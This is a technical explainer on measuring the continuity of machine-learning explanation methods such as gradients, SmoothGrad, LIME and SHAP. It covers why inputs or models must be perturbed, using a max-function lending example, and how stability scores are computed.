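# Measuring the continuity of explanations: why inputs or models must be perturbed, and how stability is scored

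## What it means for similar cases to get similar explanations

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model and an input and returns an explanation of the model's output. People use these methods because most modern models are too complicated to follow by hand. A bank can see that its model scored an applicant at 0.62, but not why. The explanation is often a list of importance scores, one for the applicant's income, one for her savings and so on. Continuity means that similar cases receive similar explanations. For example, two applicants with almost the same finances and almost the same score should not get very different explanations.

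Several popular methods can give very different explanations for nearly identical inputs. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) took a photograph of a dog and searched for a tiny alteration that would change the explanation as much as possible relative to the alteration's size. The one they found is hard to see with the naked eye. The classifier labelled both pictures "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet the two heatmaps of important pixels looked very different. Because they deliberately searched for a bad case, this result does not show how common bad cases are. Researchers have since proposed many ways to measure that. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected 362 publications that introduce measures of explanation quality, and 19 of them contain some version of the basic continuity test,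 which compares the explanations of neighbouring inputs.

### Models, inputs and explanations

A model f takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The input is a list of features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), such as income, savings and debts for a loan, or pixel values for an image. The output is a single number, such as the estimated chance of repayment or the probability of the label "dog". The explanation is written e(f, x) because a change in either the model or the input can change it. A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Explanations can also be rules, examples or sentences, but most work on continuity concerns feature attributions.

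A very small model makes the methods easier to tell apart. Suppose a lender scores applicants by f(x₁, x₂) = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant with income 0.5 and savings 0.8 scores 0.62.

The simplest explanation is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For this lender the gradient is (0.6, 0.4) for every applicant. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value, which gives our applicant (0.30, 0.32). Income has the larger weight, but her savings contributed more to her score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that with images, this method always gives a pixel with value zero an importance of zero. If the software codes black as 0, the method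 can never mark a black ball on a white background as important.

The gradient also fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a model with one feature whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the feature is responsible for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input b that represents the absence of information (an all-black image, say), follows a straight line from b to x, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

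eᵢ(f, x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The attributions then add up to f(x) − f(b), so no part of the output goes unaccounted for.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) generate altered copies of the input by switching off some of its components, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image. They run the model on every copy and fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients are the explanation. The linear model only has to match f near x, so it can be simple even when f is complex.

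SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction, reveal the features of x one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in the expected output when it is revealed. The credit can depend on the order, so they average over all orders. If the lender's average applicant has income 0.4 and savings 0.6, and the two are independent, the average score is 0.48. Our applicant's SHAP values are then (0.06, 0.08), which add up to the difference between the average score and her score of 0.62. Real models have too many features to try every order, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

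SmoothGrad is a response to a nuisance in the gradient itself. Smilkov's team shifted an image by so little that a person could not see the difference. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the function they compute has creases, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect smooth derivatives. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

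e(f, x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∇f(x + noiseₖ)

Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses much the same settings. It is less clear whether averaging makes the explanation more accurate or only makes the heatmap look cleaner. Smilkov's team judged SmoothGrad's heatmaps by eye and acknowledged that the scattered pixels might reflect how the network really decides.

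### Continuity, and why anyone wants it

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon et al., 2017) gave an early statement of the property that nearly equivalent inputs should have nearly equivalent explanations. In the notation above, if the model f is fixed and x′ is close to x, then e(f, x′) should be close to e(f, x). "Close" requires one measure of distance for inputs and another for explanations, and choosing these is a large part of measuring continuity.

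Many authors add a condition on the output. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, restrict the requirement to small variations that leave the model's response almost unchanged, and *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (2024) also requires similar outputs. This seems right, because if a little extra income changes the model's decision from refusal to approval, the applicant may need a different explanation. Montavon and colleagues instead assume that f is continuous. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, points out that most later measures assume the model is smooth and become problematic when it is not.

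Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave two arguments for wanting continuity. The first is that an explanation, to be valid at a point, should also hold near that point. An applicant who is told that her savings drove her score will assume this would still be true if she had slightly more saved. If it would not, the explanation holds only for her exact figures. The second argument is that a simple explanation can stand in for the complicated model near x. Given the gradient (0.6, 0.4), the applicant can work out that another 0.1 of savings would add 0.04 to her score, without running the model. She could not rely on this estimate if the explanation changed as soon as her savings did.

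Taken literally, the first argument is too strict. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the explanation to stay roughly constant near the input it explains, but gradient times input changes whenever the input does, even for our linear lender, and that is hardly a defect. Both arguments do, however, rule out a large change in the explanation after a small change in the input. On a made-up dataset with two features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP explanations of a linear classifier were stable, while those of a small neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points.

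### A model with a crease

Montavon and colleagues give a very simple function that produces the failure, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), for positive x₁ and x₂. As a lending rule, it scores an applicant on her income or her savings, whichever is larger. The score is continuous, since changing either feature by 0.01 changes it by at most 0.01. Where x₁ is larger, f equals x₁, so the gradient is (1, 0), and where x₂ is larger, the gradient is (0, 1). On the diagonal x₁ = x₂, the function has a crease and no gradient.

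An applicant with income 0.51 and savings 0.50 scores 0.51, and so does an applicant with the two figures swapped. The gradient gives all the importance to income for the first applicant and to savings for the second. As long as the applicants sit on opposite sides of the diagonal, their explanations differ by the same amount, however close the applicants are. Both explanations are accurate, because the model responds to only one feature on each side of the diagonal. Continuity and fidelity therefore begin to conflict here.

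Gradient times input and integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) both jump at the crease, giving (0.51, 0) for one applicant and (0, 0.51) for the other. Integrated gradients gives the same values because a straight line from the baseline to either applicant never crosses the diagonal. Shapley values do not jump if a missing feature counts as zero. When income is revealed first, it gets 0.51 and savings gets nothing. When savings is revealed first, it gets 0.50 and income gets the remaining 0.01. The averages are 0.26 for income and 0.25 for savings, and the other applicant gets the same two numbers in reverse. SmoothGrad changes gradually across the diagonal. Near it, about half the noisy copies land on each side, so the average gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5), and it moves towards (1, 0) as income exceeds savings by more.

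Sundararajan and colleagues found the same disagreement between integrated gradients and Shapley values on min(x₁, x₂), and considered the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Continuity is a reason to prefer one answer on these functions, but it is only one consideration.

The problem also occurred in a trained network when Montavon's group slowly slid a handwritten "2" from left to right across the input. The gradient-based importance scores varied strongly even though the output varied relatively little. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time, gave reasonably smooth explanations for both this network and the max function.

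### Properties that are easy to mistake for continuity

Measuring continuity means comparing the explanations of different inputs. But LIME can also give different explanations for the same applicant when it is run twice. This repeat-run variation occurs because LIME draws its altered copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was fairly robust to sampling noise, since distant copies count for little, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The gradient has no repeat-run variation, yet it still jumps on the max function. With LIME, the explanations of two neighbours can differ because of both the change in input and the random sampling, so anyone measuring continuity has to separate the two effects.

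Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. A method that returned (0.5, 0.5) for every applicant and every model would have perfect continuity and almost no fidelity.

The robustness of the model's predictions depends only on f, and means that f(x′) stays near f(x). The bull mastiff had a robust prediction and an unstable explanation. A prediction can also change while its explanation stays the same. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for applicants above a cutoff and 0 for those below it. Two applicants on either side of the cutoff get opposite decisions, but the gradient is zero for both, so their explanations are identical.

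### One property, several names

Researchers agree more on the idea than on its name. Akhtar notes that Montavon's group call it continuity, Yeh and colleagues call it sensitivity, and Dasgupta and colleagues call it consistency. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it robustness, and others call it stability. Confusingly, several of these words have a second meaning in the same literature.

"Sensitivity" is the worst name for continuity, since high sensitivity means poor continuity and the word also has other meanings in this literature. For Sundararajan and colleagues, Sensitivity is an axiom that every good method must satisfy. Under this axiom, if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. In the SmoothGrad paper, a "sensitivity map" is a heatmap of importance scores. One author can therefore praise a method for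 its sensitivity and another can criticize it for its sensitivity without disagreeing.

"Consistency" also has more than one meaning. Nauta and colleagues use it mainly for the requirement that identical inputs get identical explanations, which rules out variation between repeated runs. Lundberg and Lee use it for a requirement that compares two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in the first model as in the second, regardless of which other features are present, its score must not be lower in the first.

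Dembinsky and colleagues chose the term "continuity" because "robustness" and "stability" are easily confused with the robustness of the model. They broaden the term slightly to include changes to the model and deliberate attempts to manipulate the explanation. Any number that measures continuity is still called a stability score. A high value is good on some of these scores and bad on others, so a score means little unless the reader knows which direction is better.

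## Why observing a model in use cannot measure continuity

A bank that uses a model to score loan applicants can keep a log of each applicant's figures, score and explanation. The log is enough to judge some properties of an explanation method. For example, the bank can count the applicants who received no explanation, or look up how long each explanation took. But the log is not enough to judge continuity, which requires experimenting on the model.

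Continuity concerns pairs of cases, but each entry in the log contains only one input x and one explanation e(f, x). To check whether the method is continuous near x, the bank also needs e(f, x′) for some x′ close to x, and the log contains that only if a very similar person happened to apply.

### Two methods with the same log

For the lending rule f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), the gradient jumps at the diagonal x₁ = x₂, while SmoothGrad changes gradually across it. Suppose the log contains three applicants, and SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature. The table shows what both methods return for these three applicants and for two people who never applied.

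| Income and savings | In the log? | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) | yes | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| (0.85, 0.20) | yes | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| (0.10, 0.80) | yes | (0, 1) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| (0.51, 0.50) | no | (1, 0) | (0.53, 0.47) |
| (0.50, 0.51) | no | (0, 1) | (0.47, 0.53) |

SmoothGrad differs from the gradient only when some of the noisy copies of the input fall on the other side of the diagonal. For (0.85, 0.20), the logged applicant closest to the diagonal, about two copies in a million do. Someone who had only the log would therefore have to judge both methods the same.

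The last two people are 0.014 apart. Between them the gradient changes by 1.41 and SmoothGrad by 0.08. If the two move closer together but stay on opposite sides of the diagonal, SmoothGrad's change shrinks towards zero, while the gradient's stays at 1.41. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, in general, SmoothGrad's explanations of two inputs never differ by more than a constant L times the distance between the inputs. L grows as the noise shrinks. No such constant exists for the plain gradient of the max function.

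A log of a model's use, however long, cannot show whether its explanations are continuous, because any finite list of different inputs and their explanations fits both a function that is continuous everywhere and one that jumps somewhere between those inputs. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make a function's largest rate of change arbitrarily high even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. An observer cannot detect this from a log that lacks that pair.

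Someone who can run the explanation method on inputs she chooses is much better placed to measure continuity. She takes the applicant at (0.51, 0.50), swaps the two figures and sees the gradient jump. This works because she chooses the perturbed input x′, though choosing it well takes some care.

### Why a larger log seldom helps

With two features, a big enough log would contain the missing neighbours. Suppose every combination of values between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a neighbour is anyone within 0.1 of the applicant on every feature. Unless the applicant is close to an edge, her neighbours fill a box with an area of 0.2² = 0.04, so a log of a million people holds about 40,000 of them.

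With ten features, the box has a volume of 0.2¹⁰, or about one ten-millionth. With a million records, an applicant then has about 0.1 neighbours on average, so roughly nine applicants in ten have none. Each further feature multiplies the number of records the bank needs by five. If neighbours must lie within a straight-line distance of 0.1, which is stricter than the box, the expected number falls to about 0.0003.

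In real data, applicants cluster. Those with high incomes tend to have high savings, so a typical applicant has more neighbours than the calculation suggests. Even in the uniform example, the log contains about 30,000 neighbouring pairs, and the bank could compare the explanations within each pair. But this would leave out applicants with no neighbours, who in real data are the unusual ones.

The neighbours that the log does contain are not ideal either. Most lie near the edge of the box. With ten features, only one in 1,024 is within 0.05 of the applicant on every feature. Neighbours usually differ from the applicant in all ten features at once, so if the explanations differ, the bank cannot tell which feature was responsible. Often the model's output differs too, and then a different explanation may be correct. The bank could keep only pairs with nearly equal outputs, but that would leave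 even fewer pairs when the log already has too few.

Perturbation removes only some of these difficulties. A small deliberate change can also move the input across a crease, where a different explanation is correct. But the tester can change one feature at a time, make the change as small as she likes, and discard any altered input that changes the output.

*Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) shows how much it can help to choose the inputs. It covers functions that return a single number for each point of a grid. A tester checking whether such a function ever changes faster than a given limit must try a number of points that grows only in proportion to the number of features times the logarithm of the number of values each feature can take. The number of logged records needed to find neighbouring inputs grows exponentially with the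 number of features. The comparison is loose, because an explanation is a list of numbers, and because the test is only guaranteed to catch functions whose values would have to change on at least a fixed share of the grid to meet the limit. It can miss rarer violations.

### What researchers do in practice

Most continuity measures involve perturbing inputs or models. The best evidence comes from VXAI, a review by Dembinsky and colleagues of measures of explanation quality that need no human judges. The team reviewed 1,459 papers and screened 866 of them in full to arrive at 362 sources. They merged the more than 400 measures in these sources into 41 groups of measures that work similarly, then sorted the groups into five levels by how much contact the evaluator needs with the model.

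| Level | What the evaluator does | Groups | Groups that measure continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Looks only at the explanation and the input | 13 | 0 |
| II | Also looks at the model's outputs or internal activations | 13 | 0 |
| III | Alters inputs and watches the prediction or explanation | 7 | 4 |
| IV | Alters the model, for example by retraining it | 6 | 2 |
| V | Uses special data or a special model, for example data built so that the right explanation is known | 2 | 0 |

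The largest continuity group is the basic test on neighbouring inputs. Another group, with 10 sources, consists of deliberate attacks, which search for an input change that disturbs the explanation but not the prediction, or the reverse. Two small groups also alter inputs. One changes only the features that the explanation marks as unimportant and checks whether the explanation stays the same. The other checks whether a simple stand-in model, offered as the explanation, still agrees with the original model after the input changes. The remaining two groups alter the model, either by retraining it without its most important features or by adjusting its weights so that the explanations change but the predictions hardly change.

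All the groups that measure coverage, efficiency or consistency are on the first two levels. Coverage is whether every case gets an explanation, and efficiency is mostly computing time. The review defines consistency as a lack of variation between repeated runs, so the evaluator only has to rerun the method on an input she already has. Measures of fidelity occur on all five levels.

Such observations reveal little about continuity, as a consistency test shows. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) ran several methods three times on the same inputs and measured how far the most important features overlapped between runs, with 1 as a perfect score. The gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all scored 1.0 because they involve no randomness. None of the methods that work with altered copies of the input scored above 0.5. Despite its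 perfect score, the gradient can be discontinuous, as the max function shows.

Dembinsky's team found the pattern in the review by sorting existing measures, and their work does not prove that a continuity measure has to intervene. The pattern describes groups of measures and has exceptions within them, since the largest continuity group includes several measures that take their neighbours from a dataset. The team last searched the databases on 15 January 2025, and at least one newer measure also fits the pattern. *MESD* (2026), which concerns the fairness of explanations across groups of people, measures stability on copies of the input with random noise added and some features masked.

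Three approaches seem to measure continuity without altering any input. One uses pairs of real cases from a test set, another calculates exact derivatives of the explanation, and the third derives bounds from the model's weights.

### Pairs from a test set

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who searched for the worst alteration of the dog photograph, also proposed a measure that alters nothing. For each case xᵢ in a test set X, it uses all the other test cases within a radius ε and finds the largest ratio of explanation change to input change:

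max ‖e(f, xᵢ) − e(f, xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, over all xⱼ in X with ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ ε

A low value is good. They used this version for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, because its features are categories, and adding 0.03 to a defendant's type of charge does not produce a possible defendant. They trained a logistic regression model, used the roughly 600 test cases as possible neighbours, set the radius to 0.1, and looked at the pair with the largest ratio.

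Comparing recorded neighbours measures continuity without any intervention, but it covers only the pairs that happen to be in the test set. The largest ratio among these pairs cannot exceed the largest ratio among all possible inputs within the radius. A high value therefore shows that the explanation changes a lot between similar inputs, but a low value may only mean that no test case fell where such a change occurs. A case without neighbours gets no value. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this the weaker version, and for most of their datasets they searched for perturbed inputs instead.

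Later researchers have not always distinguished the two versions. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use what they call the discrete local Lipschitz measure, also with a radius of 0.1, but they draw 30 points from the space around each input, so their measure still relies on perturbation.

Even when an input has many neighbours, we still need to know whether their explanations should match. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives an unusually clear answer for networks of ReLU units, because it compares exact explanations. For a given input, each unit is either on or off, and all inputs with the same pattern of on and off units go through the same linear classifier. This divides the input space into flat-sided regions, each with one linear classifier. The paper's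 method, OpenBox, finds the classifier for an input and returns its coefficients as the explanation, so inputs in the same region get the same explanation.

Chu's team trained small networks to tell ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers, and sampled 600 test images for each task. They compared each image's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of scores point in the same direction. OpenBox, an exact method, reached 1 on only about half of the images. For the other half, the neighbour lay in a different region, where the network uses a different classifier, so OpenBox could have scored higher only by being less accurate. A related method in a follow-up paper, *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (2019), had the same limit.

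LIME scored much lower than OpenBox. Chu and colleagues take this as evidence that LIME explains similar images inconsistently, and they may be right. But some of the difference could arise because LIME's explanations vary between runs on the same image, and comparing each pair of images only once cannot separate the two effects.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, build real pairs into the definition itself. Their measure, explainer astuteness, is the probability that two cases from the data receive explanations at most λ times as far apart as the cases themselves, given that the cases lie within a distance r of each other:

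A(r, λ) = P( ‖e(f, x) − e(f, x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r )

Astuteness runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It suits a hospital that wants to know how often two similar patients will get conflicting explanations, but it is much less useful for finding jumps. For the max function, with applicants spread evenly over the unit square and r set to 0.01, only about 0.6 per cent of neighbouring pairs straddle the diagonal. The gradient therefore has an astuteness of about 0.994, even though it fails completely for every one of those pairs. Estimating astuteness from a log also requires neighbouring pairs, which are scarce when there are many features.

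### Exact derivatives

When the explanation is the gradient, we can calculate how fast it changes without comparing two inputs. The gradient is a list of the model's first derivatives, so the second derivatives give its rate of change. They form a table called the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of features. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁) and the Hessian is the same everywhere. The explanation therefore always changes by exactly as much as the input does, and perturbing the input could not give a more accurate answer.

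This calculation still requires more than observing a model in use. It needs the model's weights, which a log does not contain, and a differentiable explanation method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a search instead because most of the methods they tested cannot be differentiated end to end.

The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives an exact formula for the Hessian of a network whose units have smooth activation functions. But according to *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), computing second derivatives during training multiplies the computation by the number of input features, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. The same work describes an estimate that takes less computation, which perturbs the input with a little random noise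 and measures how much the gradient changes. As the noise shrinks, the estimate converges to the exact value.

Second derivatives take a lot of computation, and for ReLU networks they are also misleading. The function max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is a small ReLU network. Its gradient is (1, 0) at and immediately around (0.51, 0.50), so every second derivative there is zero. This suggests perfect continuity, but the gradient jumps to (0, 1) across the diagonal x₁ = x₂, only 0.007 away. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) notes that the second derivative is zero for ReLU networks in general. Converting a network's scores into probabilities adds some curvature, but second derivatives still miss the jumps at creases like this diagonal.

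A smooth model has no creases, but a derivative still describes only one point. For example, the smooth function f(x₁, x₂) = (1/100) × ln(e^(100x₁) + e^(100x₂)) closely approximates the max function. At (0.55, 0.45), its Hessian implies that the explanation changes by at most 0.009 times the change in the input. At (0.50, 0.50), which is 0.07 away, the limit is 50 times. An evaluator who looked only at the first point would conclude that the explanation was almost constant, even though moving to the second point changes it from roughly (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5).

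To bound how much the gradient can change across a whole neighbourhood, one therefore needs the largest second derivative anywhere in it. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that if the size of the Hessian is at most L everywhere within a radius r, the gradient changes by at most L × r. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives a similar limit. Both results are useful only if L can be found. To find it, one can calculate the Hessian at many points within the radius, which amounts to perturbing the input, or try to derive a limit from the weights.

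### Bounds computed from the weights

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) shows how to derive such limits directly for the gradient. The calculation starts from a box of inputs, with a lowest and a highest value for each feature. It carries these limits forward through the layers of the network, then backward through the steps that produce the gradient. This gives a lower and an upper limit for each importance score that hold for every input in the box. The calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) uses the same kind of arithmetic.

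This works well on the max function. In a box of plus or minus 0.1 around (0.9, 0.1), the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1, so the ReLU unit is always on and the gradient is exactly (1, 0). This proves stability for every input in the box, which no finite number of perturbations could do. Around (0.51, 0.50), the difference lies between −0.19 and 0.21, so the unit may be on or off, and the bounds on each importance score are 0 and 1. These bounds allow for the jump that the second derivatives missed.

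Like the derivatives, the method requires the weights, and it applies to the gradient but not to a sampling method like LIME. Its bounds are also often too wide. For example, if a network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the two terms cancel and both importance scores are always zero. But interval arithmetic treats the terms as if they could vary separately, so around (0.51, 0.50) it gives each score a range from −1 to 1.

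Bounds for other methods can be loose too. Khan and colleagues prove that if a model's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, then its SHAP values never change by more than 2√d × L times that change, where d is the number of features. For the max function, this limit is 2.83, while the largest ratio that occurs is about 1.14 if a missing feature counts as zero. For the photograph with 150,528 features, the limit would be 776 times L. With a bound that wide, the evaluator cannot tell whether the explanations are unstable or the bound is merely loose. To find out, she has to alter some inputs and look at the resulting explanations.

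## Choosing the small changes to the input

A tester who alters inputs must decide what kind of change to make, how large it may be, and which altered inputs still count as the same case for the model. These decisions can determine the result. *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* describes a 2020 thesis in which Hedström tested explanations of image classifiers using noise, rotations, shifts and generated images, and more than one distance measure. She concluded that a tester could easily bias the outcome by combining a particular change with a particular distance measure. *Helper Functions*, part of an online catalogue of measures from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), also says the choice of perturbation can significantly affect both the results and their interpretation.

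### Random noise and real neighbours

The simplest change is to add random noise to each feature, making a set of noisy copies. Gaussian noise is mostly near zero with a few much larger values, while uniform noise is equally likely to take any value between two limits. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) added Gaussian noise of 0.05 to make 50 copies of each test case from data on loans, bail and income. Noise reasonably approximates small measurement errors, such as an applicant rounding her income, and requires no knowledge of the data.

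Real features vary together. If a form contains both annual and monthly income, independent noise produces applicants whose monthly pay does not add up to their annual pay. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, but noise shifts each one separately. Such inputs lie off the data manifold, the part of the input space where real cases occur. The training data contained no inputs like these, so the model has to extrapolate, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. If the explanation changes sharply, it may be accurately describing a model that behaves erratically on inputs that do not occur in practice.

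Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, demonstrate the problem on the Swiss roll, an artificial dataset whose points lie on a rolled-up sheet. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05 pushed altered copies of the points off the sheet. They instead sort a set of real records into clusters of about ten and let the most central record represent each cluster. To alter a case, they find its cluster, choose at random one of the five nearest representatives of other clusters, and move the case's numerical features about 5 per cent of the way towards it. On the Swiss roll, copies made this way stayed on the sheet even when they moved 30 per cent of the way.

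Explanations were more stable on average with these neighbours than with noise. Vascotto's team had said in advance that a good stability estimate should show this, and they count it as a success. But they did not make the two kinds of change equally large, so the realistic neighbours may just have been closer to the original.

In their other, more informative check, they trained three networks on each dataset and examined whether the cases with stable explanations were also those on which all three networks agreed. Realistic neighbours gave the best result on five of the seven datasets where the networks ever disagreed, and noise did on the other two. On one of those two, a census income dataset, noise scored 0.83 and realistic neighbours 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Realistic neighbours also leave most directions untested. If all five representatives near an applicant at (0.51, 0.50) have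 much higher incomes than savings, her copies never cross the diagonal of the max function, and the tester misses the jump there.

### Substituting categories

Noise can't be added to a categorical feature, such as occupation, so its value has to be replaced with another. In their noisy copies, Vascotto and colleagues switch each categorical feature to a different value with a default probability of 5 per cent. The census dataset has seven such features, so about 30 per cent of the copies have at least one changed category. In the realistic copies, the new value comes from the nearby representative. A borrowed occupation is more likely to fit the rest of the record, although mismatches can still occur because the method borrows each feature separately.

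Agarwal and colleagues say they replace each value of a yes/no feature with a random draw that is 1 with a probability of 3 per cent. Taken literally, this would turn almost every 1 into a 0. They wanted to alter only a small fraction of the data, so they probably meant that each value flips with a probability of 3 per cent.

Many models receive a category as a group of yes/no columns, such as one for each possible occupation. If the tester flips only one of these columns, the applicant has two occupations or none. She should instead switch the whole category, and combine the columns' importance scores into one before comparing explanations, as Vascotto's team do.

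Even a valid substitution may not be a small change. Changing "teacher" to "nurse" and changing "employed" to "unemployed" each alter one feature, but the first may hardly affect a loan decision while the second may reverse it. Only someone who knows the data can judge which categories are close. In text, it is similarly hard to judge whether a synonym or paraphrase is a small change.

### Corruption that occurs in use

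With images, the tester can copy the damage that cameras and software do. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues applied JPEG compression, reduced contrast and speckle noise (a grainy interference) to every test image in three medical datasets. The compression test is useful to a hospital that stores its scans as JPEG files. The altered images are realistic as long as the damage is no worse than what occurs in practice.

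Corruption often changes the prediction too. When classifying skin images, the network ResNet50 was 91 per cent accurate on clean images, 90 per cent with reduced contrast, 77 per cent with JPEG compression and 73 per cent with speckle noise. JPEG compression must therefore have changed at least 14 per cent of the predictions, and a different explanation may be correct for those images.

Repetto and colleagues compared heatmaps on a scale where 1 means identical. Grad-CAM, which builds its heatmap from a late layer of the network, scored 0.92 with reduced contrast but 0.71 with JPEG compression. SmoothGrad scored 0.62 and 0.61 respectively. Grad-CAM may be less stable under compression, or its heatmaps may have changed because the predictions did. The averages include images whose predictions changed, so they can't be used to tell which. The contrast results are easier to trust because accuracy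 hardly changed, though individual predictions can change even when accuracy stays the same.

### Gradual changes of meaning

*Beyond the Veil of Similarity* proposes changing an image in known steps and checking whether its explanation changes correspondingly, a property the paper calls semantic continuity. In one series a triangle rotates, in another a shape fades into the background, and in a third a circle turns into a triangle. The further an image is from the start of its series, the more its explanation should differ from the first image's explanation. A rank correlation measures how closely this holds and equals 1 if the difference grows at every step.

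| Change | Grad-CAM | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, first 30 degrees | 0.97 | 0.83 | no change |
| Fading contrast | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Circle to triangle | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the model's output changes. It ranked second to Grad-CAM on rotation and contrast, but well ahead of it when the shape changed. A ranking of methods based on one kind of change may therefore not hold for another.

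LIME returned the same explanation at every angle, so its correlation was undefined. An ordinary continuity test would have given it a perfect score. Gradual changes to the input can expose explanations that fail to respond, but they are less suitable for finding jumps, because a rank correlation depends only on order. The correlation can still be 1 if the explanation changes enormously at one step and only a little at the others.

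A second experiment used generative models to add glasses to 48 faces, in 20 steps each. A classifier might not respond to the glasses, so this time the correlation compared changes in the explanation with changes in the classifier's confidence. The generators were not reliable either, so the researchers had to inspect their output and discard series in which the final face was not convincingly wearing glasses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that, in general, using a generative model to keep inputs realistic adds another model that someone must validate.

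### Changing only the unimportant features

When a tester changes only the features marked as unimportant, the explanation should stay the same. According to DFKI, this stability would also suggest that the explanation has captured the relevant features, since noise in the others did not change the model's behaviour. A version of the test for text inserts distracting phrases and counts how often their words appear in the explanation.

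The max function shows why the tester must also check the model's output. For the applicant at (0.51, 0.50), the gradient is (1, 0), so savings count as unimportant. Raising them to 0.52 changes her score to 0.52 and her explanation to (0, 1). The test works here because it shows that savings were wrongly counted as unimportant. But if a method returns (1, 0) for everyone, the tester changes only savings, the explanation never changes, and the method passes even for applicants whose score depends entirely on savings.

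The altered inputs can also be unrealistic. If the tester replaces the unimportant pixels in a photograph of a dog with noise, the result may be a sharp dog against a background that no camera would produce.

### How large a change counts as small

The meaning of a radius depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a radius of 0.1 in the box norm, which counts only the largest change to any single feature. The straight-line distance from the original input to a corner of this box is 0.14 with two features and about 39 with the 150,528 values of a photograph. The choice of norm matters even with two features. Around (0.51, 0.50), a box with a radius of 0.006 crosses the diagonal, so the gradient can change by 1.41 within it. A circle with the same radius does not reach the diagonal, which is 0.007 away, so the gradient is constant within it.

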